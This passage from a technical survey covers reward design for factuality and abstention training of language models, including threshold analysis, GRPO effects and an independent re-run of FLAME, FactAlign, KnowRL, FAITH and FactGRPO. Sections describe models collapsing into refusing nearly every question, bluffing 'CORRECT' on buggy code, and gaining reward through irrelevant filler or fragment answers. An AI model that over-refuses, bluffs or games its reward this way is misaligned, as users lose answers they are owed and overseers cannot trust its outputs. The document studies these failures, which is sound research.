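*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1, 0 and −1, which is the case *c* = 1. The table also includes two rewards from the previous section.

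| Reward for short questions | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

These thresholds describe the behaviour that would earn the most reward. To follow them, a model must have some internal signal of which answers are likely to be right, and training must teach it to act on that signal.

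### Why GRPO needs three reward values

Wei and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, presented TruthRL at ICML 2026. They compared their three-way (ternary) reward with a binary one that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. In both cases, a judge model classifies each answer.

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so a group of two answers is enough to show the effect of each reward. The table gives the two rewards and then the advantages GRPO computes from them.

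| The two answers | Binary: rewards | Binary: advantages | Ternary: rewards | Ternary: advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, wrong answer | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Abstention, correct answer | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention scores lower than a correct answer and the same as a wrong one. Training can therefore only make abstentions rarer, and in Wei and colleagues' runs they quickly fell to almost zero. Under the ternary reward, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer.

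In larger groups, the ternary reward favours an abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. With one abstention, two correct answers and five wrong ones, the average reward is −0.375, so the abstention's reward of 0 is above average. With one abstention, five correct answers and two wrong ones, the average is 0.375, so training discourages the abstention. GRPO therefore applies the 50% threshold to each question separately, using the group's answers to estimate *p*.

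### TruthRL's results

The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions for systems that look up documents. Llama-3.1-8B was tested with retrieved documents in the prompt. Training lowered its hallucination rate on CRAG (the share of questions it answered wrongly) from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. Abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%, which accounts for about two thirds of the net drop in wrong answers. The increase in correct answers accounts for the other third.

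Wei and colleagues tested the same models on three other question sets, two of which require combining several facts. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, then the share answered wrongly, both averaged over all four sets. The models abstained on the rest.

| | Starting model | Binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieval | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
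| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieval | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

The binary reward always produced the most correct answers, and TruthRL always produced the fewest wrong ones. For Llama with retrieval, TruthRL's accuracy was 7.8 points lower than the binary reward's, and its rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The binary version might be preferable for trivia, but not for looking up a drug dose. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*c*, TruthRL is better when *c* is above 7.8/28.9, or 0.27.

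Accuracy on CRAG also improved only when the models were given documents. When they answered from memory, their accuracy fell slightly after TruthRL training, which fits the earlier evidence that rewards don't teach models facts they lack.

TruthRL trained Llama to abstain selectively. On a set of difficult CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL version abstained on 84.5% and answered 15.5% wrongly, while the binary version was wrong nearly every time. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels was less selective. R-Tuning, which resembles the remedy that Gekhman and colleagues tried, applies these labels to questions that the model never gets right, here in 256 attempts. When Llama answered CRAG questions from memory, R-Tuning cut its accuracy from 40.1% to 25.8%. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, R-Tuning made it abstain 91.3% of the time. TruthRL raised Llama's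 accuracy on GSM8K from 83.0% to 84.6% and cut wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7%, even though the training used only CRAG questions.

Stronger models improved less. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 with retrieval, the average hallucination rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and accuracy stayed at about 51%.

### Changing the abstention reward and the verifier

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with different rewards for abstaining, which tests the threshold rule. The thresholds in this table come from the formula above, and the results are for CRAG with retrieval.

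| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A higher threshold led to more abstentions and fewer errors, as the rule predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best, because the model trained with it has the highest score when hallucination rate is subtracted from accuracy. But this score matches the neutral reward exactly, because it also gives an abstention 0 points. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with the neutral reward scores 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth in the intended use.

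The verifier made a larger difference. When the researchers replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, Llama abstained on almost every question and, judging by the published scores, got none right. A strict check may reject correct answers because of their wording, which would explain the abstentions. If the check accepts only 60% of correct answers, an answer needs about an 83% chance of being correct to earn as much on average as an abstention. If it accepts fewer than half, even an answer that is certain to be correct earns less on average than an abstention.

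Rewarding abstention more precisely didn't help. On questions that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, one variant gave 1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response. Accuracy minus hallucination rate on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels for which questions the model couldn't answer became outdated as it improved during training.

### KnowRL

KnowRL applies a refusal reward to models that reason at length before they answer. It also checks the reasoning, which was not done in training Meta's factual reasoning model. The claim checker uses GPT-4o-mini and a collection of reference texts, and the reward increases by as much as 1 point depending on the share of claims that are supported. Following the required format adds another point, and breaking it subtracts one.

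The fact check can move the two-thirds threshold. If 80% of the claims have support when a model refuses but only 50% when it answers, refusing earns an extra 0.3. An answer then needs a 77% chance of being correct. (These shares are invented.)

Ren and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, the hallucination rate fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave 61 fewer wrong answers and refused 61 more questions, while the number of correct answers stayed at five. After training, it answered 178 questions and got 173 of them wrong. The reward favours refusing unless an answer has about a two-thirds chance of being right, so the model still refused far too rarely on these questions.

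Most of the change seems to have come from the reward for the final answer. Without the check on the reasoning, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 60.7%, only three points higher than with it. On a Chinese counterpart to SimpleQA, leaving out the check reduced wrong answers from 58.3% to 41.0% and increased refusals. With the check but no reward for the final answer, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose to 80.7%. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding rewards for good reasoning to TruthRL, and none improved its score (accuracy minus hallucination rate). Amatya and colleagues later re-ran KnowRL along with other methods.

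In another experiment, Ren and colleagues changed the reward for refusing from 1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, which lowers the threshold to zero. Refusals rose at first, then fell as the model learned to guess, and the final hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 78.7%. They attribute the early rise to the penalty for wrong answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because refusals received the same penalty.

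### When a model stops answering

A program can check an answer against a key, but it can't check whether a model really doesn't know. Abstaining therefore pays a fixed amount every time, while answering pays only when the answer is right. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens when training offers such a choice. An unchecked response pays *b* for certain. A checked response pays *r* if the checker accepts it, which happens with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. In a GRPO group that contains both, the checked response has the higher average reward if

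$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

If the ratio is below 1, each update tends to favour the unchecked response, and the model can end up giving that response every time.

Rewards for abstention fit this form. Adding the same number to every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because the group's average rises by the same amount. Adding *c* to the rewards 1, 0 and −*c* gives 1 + *c* for a correct answer, *c* for an abstention and 0 for an error. With *r* = 1 + *c* and *b* = *c*, the condition becomes *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*), the same threshold as before. Bottman and Oblomkov trace this threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can decline to decide.

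They tested the rule on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that answered the training problems correctly 70.1% of the time. At that accuracy, the ratio is 1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

| Penalty *c* | *pr*/*b* | Accuracy needed | Abstentions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 1.90 | 37% | 1% and 3% |
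| 1.88 | 1.07 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.94 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (two runs) | 0.78 | 90% | 99% or more |

With the largest penalty, the model declined to answer even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although answering would have earned more than abstaining. The threshold is meant to apply to each question separately, but training pushed the model towards abstaining on all of them.

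The run with a penalty of 2.93 started below the threshold but didn't collapse. The "race" in the paper's title is between learning to abstain, which is the better choice at first, and learning to answer more accurately. Within 40 steps, the model's accuracy had passed the required 75%, so answering became the better choice while the model was still answering often. In the two runs with a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 77% and 80%, short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering.

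TruthRL shows another way to avoid collapse. When Qwen2.5-7B answered CRAG questions from memory, 39% of its answers were right. With TruthRL's penalty of 1, that gives a ratio of 0.78, so the model should have been at risk of collapse. After training, it answered only a third of the questions, but 74% of those answers were right. Most of the answers it stopped giving were wrong, and it kept most of the correct ones, which raised *p* on the questions it still answered.

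Other groups have reported too much abstention. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Gao and colleagues found that a fixed three-way reward can cause excessive abstention early in training that then persists. Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention faded under one penalty but became universal under a harsher one.

Standard GRPO can also alter the threshold, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven responses in a group abstain and one answers the question. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and has an advantage of 2.65. A wrong answer with a penalty of 3 has an advantage of −2.65. The penalty of 3 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 result by Che and colleagues showing that this happens whenever few of the sampled responses are answers. TruthRL also divides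 by the standard deviation, but its penalty is already 1. Bottman and Oblomkov avoid the problem by subtracting the average reward without dividing.

### When the unchecked response is "correct"

In the abstention experiments, a harsh penalty made the model too cautious. The same condition can describe a model that learns to make unfounded claims. Bottman and Oblomkov's main practical example is a model that reviews short Python functions, half of which contain a bug. It can answer CORRECT, or answer BUGGY and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails.

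One function computes a term of an arithmetic progression. The right formula is *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, but the buggy version uses *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and goes up by 2, the right result is 9 and the buggy function returns 7. A program can run both versions and confirm the bug. It can't confirm the answer CORRECT by running tests, since a function can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. The reward for CORRECT is therefore *b*, given without checking. The paper calls this answer a bluff when the function is buggy.

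Here the condition needs a correction, because CORRECT is also the right answer for half the functions. Training on those functions makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT in general, including on buggy code. For the model to become more likely to report bugs after a training step, the condition is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The success rate *p̃* gives most weight to functions on which the model still varies between the two answers. The term κ measures how strongly training on correct functions pulls the model towards CORRECT, relative to the effect of training on buggy ones. κ shrinks as the model's answers on correct functions become consistent. In the GSM8K experiment κ is zero, because "I don't know" was never the right answer.

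For the two code models, κ was close to 1 before training, so *pr*/*b* had to be about 2.1 for bug reporting to improve from the first step. The table shows one of them, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, whose counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time. The results are from step 100, with one run per setting.

| *pr*/*b* | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
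| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At 0.95 the model stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25 its rate of reporting bugs fell to 0% within 30 steps and then began to recover, which fits a pull toward not reporting that is strong early and then fades. At 3.00 the reward for finding bugs was so high that the model called more than half of the correct functions buggy. A developer who looked only at results on buggy functions would have chosen this setting.

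To show that checking matters, and not just the average reward, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which the model must determine whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In some runs, a real checker determined the reward. In matched "lottery" runs, the model received the reward at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, so the average reward was the same at the start but did not rise with better answers. In nine pairs of runs that began below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine checked runs survived.

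A simple classifier, fitted before the reinforcement learning and left unchanged, could still find the right answers in the internal activations of ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, it ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. So training had changed the models' answers but left much of their internal distinction between valid and invalid conclusions intact.

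Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a high reward for checked answers and lowering it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder puzzles, three runs that followed this schedule kept giving the checked answer on at least 67% of the puzzles where it was right. Three runs that used the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and only partly recovered. All the models in the paper have fewer than four billion parameters, so the thresholds may not apply to larger ones.

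### Rewarding stated confidence

A reward for abstention fixes one threshold during training, but people differ in how much a wrong answer would cost them. An alternative is to have the model answer and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues (2026) do this in a method called RLCR. As Bottman and Oblomkov describe it, they add a Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the stated confidence, to the reward for correctness. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

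$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true probability that the answer is right and *q* is the stated confidence. For a given answer, the average is highest when *q* equals *p*, because the second term is then zero. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

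The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, a model could say that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Antarctica, state a confidence of 0% and receive no penalty. With the correctness reward included, that answer earns 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% earns 0.36 on average.

Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. An application can deal with this by hiding answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold, such as 50% for a quiz or 90% for medical advice. TruthRL would need a new training run for each threshold. But a stated confidence helps only if someone uses it, while any reader understands "I don't know". A single number for a long answer also doesn't show which of its claims are doubtful.

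### Questions that have no answer

TruthRL and KnowRL deal mainly with facts that the model lacks. Other questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines a number *x* and then asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The right response is to say that *y* is undefined. Training only on solvable mathematics problems can make models less likely to respond this way.

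Abstain-R1 is a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its developers first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples of reasoning, abstention and clarification, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for following the format, the rewards are as follows:

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
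| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A small judge model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. The extra 0.7 rewards the model for identifying what is missing instead of producing a standard refusal. Liang and colleagues chose a strict judge for training to limit reward hacking and used a stronger one, OpenAI's o4-mini, for the final evaluation.

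On answerable questions, the incentive is the reverse of TruthRL's. A wrong answer carries no penalty and an abstention loses a point, so the model should guess even when it has almost no chance of being right. It should abstain only if it is fairly sure that the question is defective. For a model with a 50% chance of solving the problem if it has no defect, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of a defect is above 60%, provided the model could explain the defect correctly. If it couldn't, the threshold is 83%.

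Liang and colleagues report that Abstain-R1 handled unanswerable questions much better than its starting model, was competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on them, and still performed well on answerable questions. The reward depends on labels that mark each training question as answerable or not. It trains a model to recognise when a question is missing information, but if the model lacks a fact needed to answer an answerable question, the reward encourages it to make one up.

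## An independent re-run of five factuality methods

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the groups that designed them, and each group used its own starting models, questions and scoring. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and Meta's reward for factual reasoning (which they call FactGRPO). They rebuilt each method in its own paper's setup, then trained all five on one starting model and gave them the same tests. None of the published results reproduced in full, and on the shared tests almost nothing beat the starting model.

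### FAITH's reward

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) aim to train a model to answer short factual questions when it knows the answer and refuse when it doesn't. Before training, they sample six answers to each question and sort the question into one of four "knowledge states", each with its own reward value.

| | All six answers agree | The answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | Knowledge and honesty: +2 | Knowledge, no honesty: +1 |
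| None is right | Honesty, no knowledge: −1 | Neither: −2 |

"Honesty" here means only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer six times counts as honest. The test for knowledge is generous in that one right answer in six counts as knowing, but strict in that a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly would fail all six attempts about a quarter of the time.

The method adds the state to the prompt in words, because Dong and colleagues think a model can make better use of "known" or "honest" than of a number. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to give the correct answer. Reinforcement learning with PPO follows, with the reward

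$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer is correct}] + \text{value of the knowledge state}$$

At test time, one extra model predicts the knowledge state and another, the rectifier, revises the answer after reading Wikipedia passages.

The state's value depends on the question, not the answer, so for any given question a correct answer earns one point more than any other response, and a refusal earns the same as a wrong answer. By the rule for abstention rewards, the threshold for answering is therefore zero. The SFT examples don't train the model to refuse either, since they give the correct answer even to questions it doesn't know. Yet one of FAITH's two measures, truthfulness, credits refusals on unknown questions.

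The other measure, precision, is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly, unlike factual precision, which concerns claims. On Llama-3 8B, ordinary SFT averaged 62.7% over four sets of questions. Adding the knowledge state to SFT raised the average to 70.9%, reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.1%, and the rectifier raised it to 72.7%. The supervised stage therefore contributed 8.2 of the 10 points gained, and the reward only 1.2.

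### Results in the original setups

The first part of the re-run followed each paper's own protocol, as far as the released material allowed.

| | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in biography precision over ordinary alignment | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: win rate against ordinary alignment | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: change in F1@100 after three rounds of training | +24.8 | −2.6 |
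| KnowRL's released model: SimpleQA accuracy, leaving out refusals | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: gain in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

**FLAME.** Lin and colleagues released no code, so the researchers rebuilt the training data and fine-tuned all of Llama-2 70B's weights. FLAME's precision on biographies was 54.2%, higher than the published 47.9%, but the ordinary model also scored higher than in the original paper, and FLAME's gain over it was about half the published gain. Ordinary DPO again made biographies less accurate, lowering precision by 2.3 points, compared with 2.4 in the original.

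Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the finding that training for accuracy with FLAME does not make a model less helpful. The ordinary model won most of the AlpacaEval comparisons, and correcting for length made little difference. But the original reward models were never released, and the original GPT-4 judge is no longer available. Amatya and colleagues used substitutes for both and did only one training run, so they could not determine what caused the gap.

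**FactAlign.** On 190 prompts, the released model, based on Llama-3 8B, scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The gain was 3.1 points when the checker used Wikipedia instead of web search.

Retraining the small Gemma model gave the opposite result, with F1@100 falling from 42.8% to 40.1%. This run left out the general-purpose preference data used in the original training. The FactAlign paper's own run without that data also ended slightly below its starting point, so the published gain of almost 25 points seems to depend on both the extra data and the accuracy labels.

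**KnowRL.** The released model's accuracy on SimpleQA rose as published, but this measure excludes refusals. On the 500 questions in the re-run, refusals rose from 10% to 93%. The model went from nine correct answers in 449 attempts (2.0%) to two in 35 (5.7%), so its accuracy rose although it answered fewer questions correctly. Ren and colleagues had reported a refusal rate of about 41% after training, so either the released model or the test conditions must differ from theirs.

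The researchers also trained KnowRL themselves, and in four runs the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. Two of these runs skipped the supervised stage that precedes reinforcement learning, one used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's, and one did both. This collapse is consistent with the reward's two-thirds threshold for answering.

In a fifth run with the paper's settings, the model refused only 0.2% of the time, which Amatya and colleagues count as a successful reproduction. However, its average reward was −0.64, while a refusal in the right format receives at least 1. The model probably avoided collapse because it refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusals, despite their higher reward.

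In the original **FactGRPO** run, Meta trained all of the model's weights on 40 GPUs. The re-run used two or three GPUs and 400 training steps, 11% of the original number. It trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and left the original weights unchanged. The average reward hardly rose, and the number of supported claims fell. The researchers had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they say the result tests a tenth of the training rather than the method itself.

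The difference in the starting model's scores is more surprising. Before either group had trained it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a precision of 25.9% on biographies in Meta's evaluation and 35.8% in the re-run. That gap is almost half of Meta's published gain.

**FAITH.** Reinforcement learning improved precision by about as much as published on two of the four sets of questions. On the other two, precision stayed the same or fell. The researchers left out the rectifier because they lacked its training data at the time. Their model almost never refused to answer, although the method classed 17% to 56% of the questions in each set as unknown. The reward formula predicts this, and the published figures suggest the same behavior. On TriviaQA, truthfulness is about 72% of precision for every version of FAITH, as one would expect if 72% of the questions were known and the model hardly ever refused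 the rest.

### The common benchmark

For the second part, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, again using LoRA adapters. GPT-4o graded short answers to SimpleQA and to TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly, then the share it answered wrongly. The models declined to answer the rest.

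| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.4% / 15.4% | 41.6% / 47.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 11.7% | 42.4% / 46.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 15.5% | 43.5% / 45.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% / 14.6% | 40.3% / 47.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 53.4% | 23.1% / 40.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 95.1% | 17.0% / 80.1% |

No method raised accuracy significantly on either test. The models trained with FactGRPO and FAITH also guessed much more often on SimpleQA. The starting model declined to answer 81% of the questions, while the FactGRPO model declined 41% and the FAITH model none. Judged by accuracy alone, both improved slightly, by fewer than two correct answers per hundred questions, but the hallucination rate (the share of questions answered wrongly) more than tripled with FactGRPO and rose sixfold with FAITH.

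VeriScore checked the long answers, which were biographies and replies to fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval. The researchers also had a language model remove claims that didn't address the prompt. The "relevant" columns count only the supported claims that remained.

| | Biographies: claims | Precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1 | Instructions: precision | Relevant precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
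| Starting model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two improvements were statistically significant, both on biographies. FAITH improved relevant precision, but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO raised relevant F1 by 0.017 over the starting model.

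Even that small gain depends on the claim budget *K*, which the researchers set at 20 for biographies. The gain is no longer significant at 23, the median after they added their second FactGRPO run to the pool. The gain also may not come from the reward, because before the relevance filter, FactGRPO's F1 fell from 0.394 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.383 after reinforcement learning.

### Behaviour that the rewards favoured

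Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity more than accuracy and relevance. Their evidence is stronger on which outputs a reward would score highly than on whether training made the model exploit those preferences.

FactGRPO rewards filler, meaning true claims that don't answer the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. An answer to a question about a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 on precision. Neither answer earned the relevance bonus, but that bonus is worth at most 0.1. Both answers came from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run that included it gave almost the same scores.

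However, the trained model didn't produce much more filler than the others. About 36% of its biographies contained some, at the bottom of the range for methods that write long answers. On average, it wrote 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, compared with 1.4 for the starting model, and 4.4 per instruction, compared with 4.0. Filler raises the reward, but 400 steps of training did not clearly teach the model to add it. In Meta's much longer runs, leaving out the relevance term clearly lowered the win rate.

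FAITH's short answers have a simpler cause. Its biographies shrank from 274 words to three during the supervised stage, which used short answers to quiz questions as examples, and stayed at three words after reinforcement learning. The reward tolerates this brevity because it counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so a fragment such as "Paris" can pass for "Paris, France".

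KnowRL's reward was also designed for questions with short reference answers. On open-ended prompts, two of its three parts stopped working. The format check looks for tags that the model never produced on such prompts, and the fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, and ordinary questions don't include one. The answers became longer and less precise, although most of the drop in precision had again appeared at the supervised stage.

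The researchers also scored the answers from FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and the starting model with all five rewards. Only two rewards clearly favoured the model trained on them. FactAlign's reward scored its own model slightly above the starting model. FactGRPO's favoured its own model only because every other model's answers failed the format check. FLAME's scored the starting model's answers above FLAME's. If a reward doesn't favour the answers of the model trained on it, the training probably didn't change those answers much, so these results may be due as much to weak training as to badly designed rewards.

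### How the measurement changes the result

The difference between methods was often smaller than the effect of a change in how the researchers scored the same answers.

- **Relevance.** Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on instructions, leaving FAITH aside.
- **Evidence.** Replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered the precision of long biographies by about 20 points. The starting model fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.
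- **The value of *K*.** For one set of answers from the starting model, F1 was 0.44 with *K* at 5 and 0.33 with *K* at 29.
- **The judge.** Regrading TruthfulQA with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the labels. The starting model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%.
- **Extraction.** When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

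Changing the evidence source also changed the ranking. FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower precision on biographies than the starting model when claims were checked with web search, but higher precision when they were checked against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was significant. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Most of the difference therefore comes from details that are on the web but not in the Wikipedia article. A model trained on one source and tested on the other could seem to lose accuracy because it had learned to include details found only in the first source.

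The rule for scoring answers with no claims can matter even more. FAITH's precision on instructions was 10.1% because such answers count as zero. Leaving them out raises it to 78.1%, which would be the highest figure in the comparison.

These changes in scoring mainly affect differences of a few points, and the large failures remained. FactGRPO and FAITH still did far worse than the starting model on TruthfulQA with the second judge, and KnowRL's biographies were still less precise when checked against Wikipedia.

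### How often the claim checker is right

To test VeriScore, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 of the claims it had extracted, 50 from each of the five trained models and the starting model. They could see the prompt, the claim in its context and the search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They agreed that 24 were not claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported.

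The two people agreed with each other on 78% of claims, and VeriScore gave the same verdict as they did on 84% of those. The checker therefore did fairly well by human standards, although the 84% leaves out the claims that people found hardest to judge.

Its mistakes were mostly in one direction. When VeriScore accepted a claim, the people confirmed 97% of its verdicts, but when it rejected one, they confirmed only 65%. This could make a large difference to the scores. If the same rates held for all claims, an answer with a measured precision of 35% would have support for about 57% of its claims:

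$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

This correction is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the rates come from the easier cases. The relevance filter had a similar bias. People agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of those to remove one, so the fall in precision after filtering probably overstates the amount of filler.

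Other checkers can err in the opposite direction. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports that automatic labels for claims from FActScore biographies miss about one unsupported claim in three. Training on labels like these would often reward false claims, whereas a reward based on VeriScore would more often withhold credit for true ones.

For training, a checker's error rate matters less than whether that rate is the same for all answers to a prompt. If a checker rejects a third of the true claims in every answer, the more accurate answer will still tend to score higher, and the errors mostly add noise. If it rejects true claims more often when they are phrased a certain way, training will teach the model to avoid that phrasing. The audit doesn't distinguish between these cases because it sampled at most one claim per answer.

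One response is to make training depend less on doubtful verdicts. *FARCA* (2026) notes that earlier methods usually put the checker's output directly into the reward, so a mistaken verdict can push the model in the wrong direction. Its method links each verdict to the words that express the claim and accounts for the verdict's reliability. The paper reports better factual accuracy and stable training, but these results again come from the method's own developers.

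### Limits of the re-run

The common benchmark is a weak test of the rewards, because the last stage of training barely changed the models. It changed accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues think the supervised stage had already set the length and format, leaving little for the reward to change. But in Meta's original experiment, online training raised average precision from 55.9% after the supervised stage to 68.1%. The small adapters and short training are therefore at least as likely to explain FactGRPO's small change. This explanation is weaker for FAITH, whose developers also used LoRA.

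FLAME's test on the common benchmark also departed from the method. Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers written by Llama-2 70B and by people rather than from its own answers, which is close to what FLAME was designed to avoid.

The starting model may have reduced the gains further. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained extensively as an assistant, whereas FLAME and FAITH originally started from pretrained models. FactTune's gains were also smaller on a model that had already had chat training.

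The researchers trained each method once, so they can't tell how much another run would differ. All five methods together took about 140 GPU-hours on the common benchmark. The tests could detect a gain of 0.017 in F1, so they would have picked up gains as large as Meta's. No such gains appeared, which is good evidence that these lower-compute versions don't reproduce the published results, though the full versions still might.

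Some of the findings don't depend on the low-compute training. The FLAME re-run trained a 70-billion-parameter model in full and found half the published gain in accuracy. Of the FactAlign and KnowRL models released by their original developers, one kept a modest gain when judged on a different checker's evidence, and the other's gain disappeared once refusals were counted.

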